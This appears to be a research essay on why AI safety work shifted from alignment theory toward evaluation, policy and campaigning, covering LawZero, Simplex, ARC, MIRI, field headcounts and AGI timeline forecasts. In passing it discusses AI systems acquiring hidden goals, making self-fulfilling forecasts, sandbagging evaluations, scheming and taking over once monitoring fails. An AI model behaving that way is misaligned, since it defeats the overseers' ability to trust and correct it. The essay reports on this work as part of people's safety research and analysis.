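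Another experiment used strings of tosses from 29 coins with evenly spaced biases. A network that has learned about all 29 should at first get worse at predicting tosses of the fair coin. Before any toss, it gives heads a probability of one half, and its expected error is 1 bit. After one head, the coin is probably biased towards heads as far as an ideal predictor can tell, so the predicted probability of another head rises to about 66%. Because the coin is actually fair, this raises the expected error to about 1.07 bits, and it returns to 1 only after many more tosses. Networks that Simplex trained showed the same temporary rise.

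Simplex thinks a language model may adopt different personas because the prompt shifts the model's beliefs about which kind of writer it is imitating. If so, how the model behaves in one situation depends on everything else it was trained on, which would make it hard to judge from a few tests. Simplex also expects its theory to improve interpretability tools, which currently rely on guesses about how networks arrange information.

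But Simplex knew the hidden process because it built the coins and the three-state machine itself, and nobody knows the process behind human writing. In April 2026 Levinson, supported by a scholarship from Simplex, was still investigating in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* whether models trained on ordinary text contain similar shapes. The Astera Institute funds Simplex and was paying for it to expand its team in 2025.

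### LawZero: an AI that predicts and does not act

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He thinks AI systems acquire hidden goals because developers train them first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to produce answers that people reward. LawZero wants to train a system called Scientist AI that has no preferences about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument that it would be safe.

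LawZero would rewrite the source material before training. A web page's claim that the earth is flat would become a record of who made the claim and when. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and open hypotheses would appear as plain factual statements. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text in which someone begs not to die, whereas Scientist AI would have to explain why a person wrote it, and so should be less likely to adopt the wish itself.

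The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the dataset and a prior. Its training must never depend on the effects of its answers. For example, a public prediction that a bank will fail could start a run that causes the failure. If developers rewarded the predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero would instead train it only to explain a fixed dataset.

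Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code would use the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm. If answering were too much more likely to cause that harm than not answering, the system would withhold the answer. The same check could apply to actions proposed by other companies' AI agents.

To cause a disaster despite the check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training rewards it. In their central theorem, they prove that under those assumptions the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is small.

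The paper's argument depends heavily on the claim that coordinated errors are rare. If a disaster required 50 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability would be one in 10^50. But a network's errors are seldom independent, and a single flaw could produce all 50. The paper argues that dangerous predictors are rare, but its proof assumes this. It also gives requirements for rewriting the sources but no finished method. Its guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

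LawZero is by far the largest of the new groups. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026 it announced up to CAD $300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026).

### Did they drift towards applied work?

LawZero has moved furthest towards a product. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, hoped to have 100 within a year, and was developing products to sell. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that customers could attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The guardrail was already part of the plan when LawZero launched, so the organisation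 seems to be reaching its second stage rather than losing interest in theory. LawZero is still a nonprofit, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought the product.

Timaeus also had applications in mind from the start. In its founding announcement, it promised "understanding-based evals" alongside fundamental breakthroughs. By early 2025 it was working with the UK's AI Security Institute on whether a model passes a test because it has memorised the answers or because it can do the task. They were also studying how far a thief could compress a stolen model, which affects how hard it is to smuggle one out of a data centre. Timaeus said such projects would test its methods on real systems and earn it credibility with the people who build them.

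The group hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for leading models within six to twelve months. A year later, its researchers were publishing the bracket experiments, which were still far from work on leading models. Some work in the same tradition has become more abstract. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), for example, studies how the structure of a simple idealised computer program appears in the geometry around it. Other researchers, meanwhile, were applying the methods to larger networks, including a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

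In mid-2025, Simplex was expanding both its theory and its applied work, and it wanted to apply its findings to large language models. ARC, by contrast, used to study rare outputs in language models, where its methods beat simple sampling. According to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team then moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights. An ARC researcher wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since joining as an intern in 2022. That is an insider's impression, but it is consistent with the move to theory, since ARC now has smaller problems that it can finish.

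### People who moved the other way

Paul Christiano, the most prominent person to return to theory, came back in August 2026 to run ARC, which he founded, after a period advising the US government. He announced in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months on its research. He is still involved in policy and company oversight. He kept a one-day-a-week government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

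Bengio made a similar move earlier. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. The companies carried on, and in spring 2024 he began the technical work that became LawZero. He still campaigns. In October 2026 he appealed to researchers at the leading companies, some of whom he had trained, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

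In a less famous case, a manager left MIRI and began full-time alignment research on 1 January 2026. The manager had built up MIRI's communications team and then helped launch its book about the dangers of superintelligence. The new research was on natural abstractions, John Wentworth's attempt to explain why different minds might settle on the same concepts. If they do, people might be able to find the concepts they care about inside an AI. The manager left for personal reasons, because there was too little to do after the launch and mathematical problems suited them better than communications. They left on good terms, thought that both policy and technical work were still needed, and were waiting to hear about a grant.

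So only Bengio clearly changed course because campaigning had achieved too little. Three people are far too few to offset the movement towards evaluations and policy, but they show that a move into government or public advocacy need not be permanent.

### Why they stayed

Christiano gives the most explicit case for theory. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Researchers can try to shape how a model generalises from its training, but every such method might fail if very capable models always learn to pursue whatever training rewards. They can monitor a model for dangerous actions, but only while humans can still recognise a dangerous action when somebody points it out. They might also learn from evaluations that a model is misaligned and not know how to fix it.

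If that happens, policy can provide more time, probably months or years. Christiano expects those months to be chaotic, with people busy dealing with immediate threats and AI systems still unreliable at conceptual research, so he would like that research done beforehand. The former MIRI manager, arguing from the side of those who want AI development to stop, said that nobody wants it to stop forever, so a technical solution will be necessary anyway.

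A reader of Christiano's post objected that it makes little sense to ask whether current methods will keep working, since Christiano himself says today's models are already misaligned. Christiano replied that he meant a worse failure, in which developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He also conceded a good argument against his choice to work on theory, which is that developers are nowhere near the limits of existing methods and takeover may well happen because they apply those methods badly. In that case, another engineer working on monitoring might do more good than another theorist at ARC.

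The newer groups focus more on causes. LawZero thinks that imitation and reward produce hidden goals, and that guarding against the results one at a time does not remove their cause. Simplex studies what training makes a network represent, and Timaeus studies how the data shape those representations. None of them thinks this work requires decades. Timaeus chose projects that could produce useful results on different timelines and expected AI to speed up the group's research.

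Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for one small organisation. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out by August 2027.

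## Whether groups moved or new ones arrived

Bengio, Christiano and the former MIRI manager are only three people in a field of more than a thousand, and the groups that went the other way may also matter little. AI safety grew quickly after 2022. If most newcomers went into testing and policy, hardly anyone may have changed their mind, and it would be more useful to ask why new people and money went where they did.

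Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is the fullest public headcount. McAleese had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents in 2022, and the 2025 figures are 604 and 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from about 25% to 45%. This group covers policy research, government offices, advocacy, forecasting and a grantmaker. The analysis originally gave 620 and 489, or 44% non-technical, but that version listed Apart Research twice.

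Technical work doubled over the same three years, so policy work did not grow by shrinking it. If non-technical workers had kept their 2022 share of the field, they would number 276 out of 1,104 people, 224 fewer than McAleese found. If those 224 had all come from technical work, they would have been three-quarters of the people doing it in 2022. McAleese records only three technical groups as having closed since then, with 25 people between them: MIRI's research side, the Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University. A list compiled in 2025 may well miss other closures, but it would have to miss a great many to account for 224 people.

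### Who employs the policy staff

McAleese's tables give a founding year for every organisation and itemise 489 of the 500 non-technical FTEs. They can be sorted like this:

| Non-technical staff, September 2025 | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and CAIS | 10 | 2% |
| Other organisations that existed by 2022 | 289 | 59% |
| Organisations that began in 2023 or later | 190 | 39% |

CAIS kept its research programme, so it only partly pivoted, and counting it here gives a generous estimate of how much pivots contributed. MIRI and CAIS each have five non-technical FTEs, so together they account for 10 of the roughly 400 people added to non-technical work, or 2.5%. The Centre for the Governance of AI alone has 40.

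ControlAI (10) and the AI Futures Project (5) are new organisations, but some of their founders or early staff had worked on alignment or surveyed it. Counting everyone at both as a convert raises the total to 25, about 6% of the increase. The true number could be higher, because a table of organisations does not record individual career moves.

Pivots matter more in campaigning than in policy work as a whole. McAleese classes 79 of the non-technical FTEs as advocacy, and the same four groups account for 25 of them, nearly a third. An explanation based on people changing their minds may therefore fit public campaigning fairly well but policy work as a whole poorly.

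Of the 190 FTEs at new organisations, 85 work for governments: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 on the policy side of the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. The remaining 105 work at 16 other organisations, the largest being the protest group PauseAI, with 20.

New organisations are just as important on the technical side, where they employ 243 of the 604 FTEs (40%). So they did not by themselves tilt the field towards policy, but they changed what technical staff work on, because some of the largest were evaluation groups.

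### Was the share really 25% in 2022?

The 2025 tables list 294 non-technical staff at organisations that existed by 2022, including CAIS. McAleese estimated that the whole field had 100 in 2022. Either these organisations have roughly tripled their non-technical staff or the earlier estimate missed many of them.

The 2022 count probably missed many groups that already existed. The 2025 list includes Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. All four date from 2019 or earlier, and together they have 75 FTEs. If the 2022 count had included them, very little of its total would be left for everyone else.

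The two years can be compared on the same basis by assigning every organisation that existed in 2022 its 2025 staff. That gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs for 2022, a non-technical share of 43%. The 2025 share in the same tables is 45%, so with this adjustment the large shift towards policy shrinks to less than two percentage points.

That surely goes too far, because most organisations grew after 2022 and policy institutes may have grown fastest. But McAleese's own growth rates also cast doubt on the 25%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth at about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff, whereas non-technical staff would have had to grow 71% a year to go from 100 to 500 in three years. Applying the published rates backwards from 2025 gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, a non-technical share of 40%. This is hardly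 independent evidence, because McAleese's curves also assume that organisations have always had their current staff. The rates also describe a trend that begins in 2010, rather than growth since 2022 alone.

Some evidence points to faster growth in policy work. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300. The term had become fashionable and is easy to add to a profile, but that probably doesn't explain all of the nearly sevenfold rise.

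The non-technical share in 2022 was therefore most likely between 25% and 43%. Policy work's share grew, but probably by less than the 20 points in the headline figures.

### How far the 2025 count can be trusted

McAleese found organisations with Google's AI search tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers. In the comments, people who work at the organisations corrected some of the estimates. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at about 18; McAleese had estimated 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, although McAleese had tried to count only relevant work in estimating 25 full-time equivalents there.

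Rerunning the shares without the doubtful entries shows how much they matter:

| Entries included | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the tables | 604 | 489 | 45% |
| Without AI companies and government bodies | 463 | 384 | 45% |
| Also without five broad policy institutes | 463 | 304 | 40% |
| Also without training programmes and shared workspaces | 385 | 304 | 44% |

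The five institutes are the four named above and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The last row excludes MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Apart, which mainly train or host other researchers. The share stays between 40% and 45% in every row, so it doesn't depend on any single questionable category.

Missing entries are a bigger problem, because nobody can test their effect by removing them. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought that many people work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, especially universities, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that the count really measures staff at AI safety organisations. If it misses 200 academic researchers, including them would lower the non-technical share from 45% to 38%. It may also miss policy scholars, and including them would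 raise the share again.

The figures for AI companies are even less reliable. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the teams that adjust models' behaviour after their initial training at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". The total depends almost entirely on whether making a chatbot follow instructions counts as safety work. It seems better to leave the companies out of a history of independent groups.

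### Evaluators and theorists

Evaluation counts as technical work, so the split between technical and non-technical staff doesn't show the shift toward it. In McAleese's tables, METR has 31 FTEs and Apollo Research has 19, together 8% of technical staff. Adding the UK institute's 50 technical staff brings evaluation to 100 FTEs, or 17%. Almost none of these positions existed in 2022, so the three organisations account for about a third of all technical growth.

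Some of METR's staff had done the same work at ARC. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* put ARC's evaluation effort at 13 FTEs in 2023, with about 50 people doing similar work elsewhere. So of METR's 31 staff, perhaps 13 came with the spin-out and 18 joined later.

On these figures, 600 of the 1,104 people in the field (54%) were doing evaluation, policy or campaigning by September 2025, counting the 100 evaluators and the 500 non-technical workers.

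Even that may be an undercount. McAleese files Transluce, with 15 FTEs, under interpretability, but Arb Research lists among Transluce's work an investigation of how truthful OpenAI's o3 model was before release, which is an evaluation. But many new groups chose to study how models work. Seven interpretability groups that began in 2023 or later, including Timaeus and Simplex, have 65 FTEs between them, more than METR and Apollo combined.

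McAleese lists four groups under agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency: MIRI with 10 FTEs, Dovetail Research with 5, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. MIRI's pivot removed 10 of these 18 FTEs from agent foundations but added only 5 to advocacy, a very small increase for that category.

If ARC's 4 theorists are included and every group had its 2025 staff in 2022, theory made up 21 of 386 technical FTEs (5.4%) that year. By 2025 it was 12 of 604 (2.0%). Had MIRI kept its 10 researchers, it would have been 22 of 614 (3.6%). Growth elsewhere in the field therefore explains slightly more than half of the fall, and MIRI explains the rest. The numbers are so small that one wrong guess about MIRI's staff would change the result. Some of MIRI's researchers continued to work on alignment elsewhere, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

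### What the annual reviews add

The annual reviews of technical safety estimate staff by research agenda instead of by organisation. They leave out policy and activism, so they are evidence only about the balance between evaluation and theory. The totals in the table below are sums of the separate estimates in each review.

| FTE estimates | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| General capability evaluations | 100+ | 100+ |
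| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 10–50 | 100+ |
| All evaluation and red-teaming entries | at least 110 | at least 361 |
| Theory, without work on cooperation between agents | about 14–86 | 14–73 |

Changes in how the reviews were compiled probably account for most of the growth in evaluation, which seems to have more than tripled in a year while theory stood still. The 2024 review had two entries for evaluation and the 2025 review had twelve, including separate ones for deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Arb Research allows the same people to appear under several agendas, and METR is named under three of the twelve. The reviewers also spent about two hours on each entry instead of one, and collected about 800 links, up from 300 the year before.

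The double counting is clear in the 2025 review's interpretability figures. The review lists 30–60 FTEs under "pragmatic interpretability" and another 30–60 under "other interpretability", but names the same ten people under both. The same crude addition gives at least 384 FTEs for interpretability, slightly more than for evaluation.

Of the directly comparable entries in the table, only red-teaming clearly grew, from at most 50 to at least 100. The ranges for theory are so wide that a loss of ten people might not show, and the 2025 review gives no estimate for its main agent foundations entry. Still, neither review suggests that theory grew at close to the 20% a year that Arb Research reports for the field.

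These counts all stop in late 2025, and a single organisation can substantially change the smaller ones. McAleese counted 10 FTEs at LawZero, which had about 40 staff by July 2026. Not all of them do research, but if LawZero's work on Scientist AI counts as foundational, this one new group may already have replaced the researchers the field lost when MIRI left.

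## The case that shorter timelines caused the shift

Shorter timelines could explain both why MIRI pivoted and why so many newcomers chose evaluation and policy work. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most cognitive work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The argument is that foundational research reduces risk only after it is finished and developers use it, which may take a decade or more. If powerful AI arrives first, the research is worth little. An evaluation can take a few weeks and a law perhaps a couple of years, so they lose much less of their value when powerful AI is expected sooner. As timelines shortened, someone who cared only about reducing risk would have had more reason to leave research for evaluation or policy, and a newcomer would have had more reason to start there.

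Even if the reasoning is sound, it explains the shift only if the people who moved to evaluations and policy work had shortened their own timelines beforehand.

### A worked example

Suppose a research programme takes ten years and a policy effort takes two, and neither helps unless it finishes before powerful AI arrives. Suppose also that research finished in time reduces risk twice as much as policy finished in time, and that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within m years, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m).

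| | 50% chance of AI within 40 years | 50% chance of AI within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research finishes in time | 84% | 25% |
| Chance that the policy finishes in time | 97% | 76% |
| Expected value of the research | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Expected value of the policy | 0.97 | 0.76 |

When the median timeline falls from 40 years to 5, policy work loses about a fifth of its value and research loses 70%. They are worth the same at a median of eight years. But if finished research were worth four times as much as policy work, research would remain the better choice until the median fell below four years. So two people with the same timelines can reasonably make different choices if they value finished research differently.

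The example treats research and policy as alternatives, but policy might also give research more time. Under short timelines, a policy effort that delayed AI by eight years whenever it finished in time would raise the research's chance of finishing in time from 25% to 76%, provided somebody was still doing the research.

### How far forecasts moved, and when

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a survey one year earlier, that date was 2060. The forecast date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between the two surveys.

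These researchers had been surprised by recent progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until around 2027, but models could do it by 2024 at the latest. Even so, their new median forecast was still 24 years away. In the worked example, a ten-year research programme would have a 75% chance of finishing in time, so this survey gave little reason to abandon one.

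Timelines on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, were much shorter. Users forecast when a weaker form of AGI would arrive, which must pass the maths section of a US college entrance exam and play a difficult video game, among other things. A stronger form must also get through two hours of questioning by someone trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a car from instructions. The October 2022 figures come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the others from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

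| Date of forecast | Weaker AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023, around the release of GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the forecast for the weaker form had already fallen by about 14 of an eventual 17 years, and the forecast for the stronger form by 17 of an eventual 26. People who followed the field closely had mostly adopted short timelines before ChatGPT and GPT-4 made them widely known.

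Other careful forecasters disagreed. Hadshar also reports on a tournament that ended on the same day in October 2022. Its superforecasters, who had a strong record on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI, under a definition that falls between the two Metaculus ones. The tournament's experts gave 2046.

The best record of individual timelines is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It lists dated median forecasts for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's figure for early 2020 is a rough inference from a prediction he made about 2040.

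| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Both men then lengthened their timelines during 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. By February 2026, the Metaculus median for the stronger form of AGI was 2033, two years later than a year earlier. That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025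 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Timelines shortened again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters' models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute that much by November.

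*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured how fast AI is automating AI research, which is a separate question from whether an excellent AI researcher would soon become excellent at everything else. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold it back.

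A much larger panel, surveyed in spring 2026 before METR's estimate, was also more cautious. The survey is covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median was 2050 for AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, and that experts had also underestimated it.

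### MIRI's timelines were already short

MIRI is the best case for examining how timelines affected a theory group, because it explained its pivot and polled its staff. In autumn 2023, it asked its researchers how many years away AGI was, and most answered. The 2024 strategy update in which MIRI explained its pivot reported a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, which was pulled up by one answer of 52 years.

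Those are short timelines, but the update gives no earlier poll to compare them with, and it describes MIRI's timelines as short before 2023. The releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still made some staff more pessimistic, because it seemed more plausible that developers could build a dangerous system with few or no new algorithmic ideas. Those staff members' timelines therefore shortened, but probably not by decades, as much as Metaculus users' timelines had.

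A median of nine years would not settle the choice anyway, because research would still be slightly ahead of policy under the worked example's assumptions, at 0.93 against 0.86. MIRI preferred policy because it also expected little from research and had found that the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

MIRI does include the delay argument in its reasoning. It had become more pessimistic that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. That argument depended both on timelines and on a low opinion of what researchers could finish in nine years.

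### Research on a short deadline

One reader of MIRI's update disputed that opinion and thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, because only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to it and scientific ideas sometimes arrive suddenly. Einstein, for example, published special relativity and other major results in a single year. But the same comment notes that physicists had already spent decades looking for the ether. The breakthrough was slow if measured from when people began working on the problem, and nobody in 1895 could have planned on having it by 1905.

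People have continued to take up theoretical work despite short timelines. Timaeus, Simplex and LawZero all started after most of the fall in Metaculus timelines. Christiano returned to ARC's theory work in August 2026 and expected some answers from it within a year.

Someone with short timelines could also plan to have AI systems do the alignment research. Developers would build a system capable of useful research but still weak enough for people to supervise. They would check its results and use them to align a stronger system, which could then do more of the research. One proposed way to check results is debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers before a judge. The hope is that recognising a flaw another system has pointed out is easier for the judge than finding it alone.

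Arb Research found a dozen publications in 2025 on using existing models to align later ones, and Google DeepMind had a team for automated alignment research. Leaders of the big AI companies gave dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research.

If this plan works, the delay before research produces useful results shrinks as the deadline approaches. Suppose AI systems could do the last eight years of the ten-year programme in one year. The programme would then take three years and have a 66% chance of finishing in time, even under the short timelines in the example. Research would be worth 1.32 and policy 0.76, which reverses the earlier result.

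The plan's weakness is that it needs an AI good enough to do alignment research before anyone has solved alignment. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that companies were not on track to align an AI that outperforms human researchers, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely bad. Christiano's doubts about AI systems' conceptual research, which led him back to theory, also apply to this plan.

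This plan may still have drawn people away from independent theory. It depends on the strongest models, which the companies own, so a small nonprofit might have left the research to the companies. Someone outside the companies would still have to test whether the AI researcher could be trusted, which is evaluation work. Short timelines could therefore lead a person to move from theory to evaluations without losing hope in alignment research.

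### Laws and treaties take time too

Passing a modest law in one American state takes roughly two years. California enacted SB 53 about nineteen months after Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. But MIRI wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and ControlAI's British bill still lacked government support after about two years of briefings.

If the policy effort in the worked example takes five years instead of two, it is worth 0.50 under short timelines, the same as the research. If it takes longer than five years, the research is worth more. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI made a similar point in a dissenting note to its strategy update. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement than from substantial regulation within one to three years. She wanted MIRI to keep a strong focus on research, including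 technical work that regulators could use.

MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but said that every other plan looked worse. It did not claim that policy would be quick, but it thought early work could set precedents for governments to build on if a disaster frightened them into acting. This is reasonable, since politicians can move much faster in an emergency than they normally do, but it makes the payoff depend on a disaster whose timing nobody controls.

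The delay argument supports evaluations much better than it supports treaties. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within days of METR's estimate, and a company or government could in principle act on a finding like that just as quickly.

### Do the dates fit?

If shorter timelines caused the shift, groups should have moved soon after their own timelines shortened, and the people with the shortest timelines should have moved first. The shift should also have slowed when timelines lengthened.

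The order of events broadly fits this explanation. Metaculus forecasts of the time until advanced AI fell steeply in 2022 and early 2023. CAIS published its statement on extinction in May 2023, and MIRI changed its strategy and Apollo Research began testing models the same year. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also made politicians and the public interested in AI in the same period, so groups would have moved at the same time whether they were responding to shorter timelines or to officials' new interest.

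Individual histories fit this explanation less well. Kokotajlo's median timeline fell by 20 years during 2020, but he joined OpenAI two years later and founded the AI Futures Project only after leaving in 2024. MIRI had short timelines but stayed out of policy until 2023. Lifland's history fits better. His median fell from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, as he moved from surveying alignment research to working on the scenario that became *AI 2027*.

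The lengthening of timelines in 2025 had no obvious effect on the shift. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, OpenAI's first reasoning models encouraged short timelines in late 2024 and early 2025, but scepticism followed later in 2025. ControlAI nevertheless took its briefings to North America. This is a weak test of whether timelines drove the shift, because Kokotajlo's median forecast was still only five years away in January 2026, too soon for a ten-year programme. Organisations also can't replace their staff every time a forecast moves by two years.

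The clearest link between a forecast and a political demand came in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown in the same post that shortened their timelines, but they were already doing policy work. Christiano's case is more informative because he had planned to spend most of the following six months on theory. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better. A pause would also give ARC's research more time, so he could call for one without giving up on theory.

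## The case that lost faith in technical solutions caused the shift

Someone can expect powerful AI to be decades away and still give up on alignment research because they think its methods are failing. In the earlier worked example, research had a value of 1.68 and policy 0.97 when the median arrival date was 40 years off. If the person in that example decided that finished research was only half as likely to work, its value would fall to 0.84 and policy would become the better choice, even though their timeline hadn't changed. Similarly, someone who expects powerful AI soon would still choose research if they valued finished research highly enough.

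In practice the two are hard to separate, because people who call alignment too hard usually mean too hard in the time available.

### MIRI's argument

From 2017, MIRI's leaders put most of their hope in finding new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. They wanted a kind of AI whose thinking people could follow. They kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

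Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI's execution or theory was at fault, the project's failure would be weak evidence of what other researchers could achieve.

At that point MIRI considered hosting a range of research approaches, or exploring until it found a new one to commit to, rather than turning to policy. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from others. The search did not go well. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee defended an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

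MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 writing up why it thought the situation was so bad. It later said the main reason was that people understood far too little about how to align a system smarter than themselves. MIRI thought most alignment researchers were either working on something other than the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away, and that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction.

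One difficulty is that developers may get only one attempt at aligning an AI able to overpower people. Engineers normally learn from failures, but people might not survive the first failure with such an AI. Many people in the field worried about this through most of the 2010s, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Practising on weaker systems would help if the methods still worked on stronger ones and there was time to practise.

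MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human range of ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to the strongest. If general AI advances that quickly, researchers will have little time to study systems that are about as capable as a person and with which mistakes are still safe.

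In January 2024, MIRI judged it "very unlikely" that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky took the stronger view that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them (running a copy of a brain as software), and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On this view, even a few extra decades of ordinary research might not be enough.

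MIRI asks for an indefinite halt because a pause of two or three years would be of little use if the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks. If governments will not agree to a halt, MIRI wants them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

Loss of faith in technical research was clearly part of MIRI's pivot, but it does not explain the timing. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research programme in 2020 and moved to policy in 2023. Despair about research made MIRI ready to do something else, but the public's response to warnings in 2023 persuaded it that policy was worth trying. One person who replied to readers on MIRI's behalf said that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be much less keen on government intervention.

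### Leaders who moved without giving up

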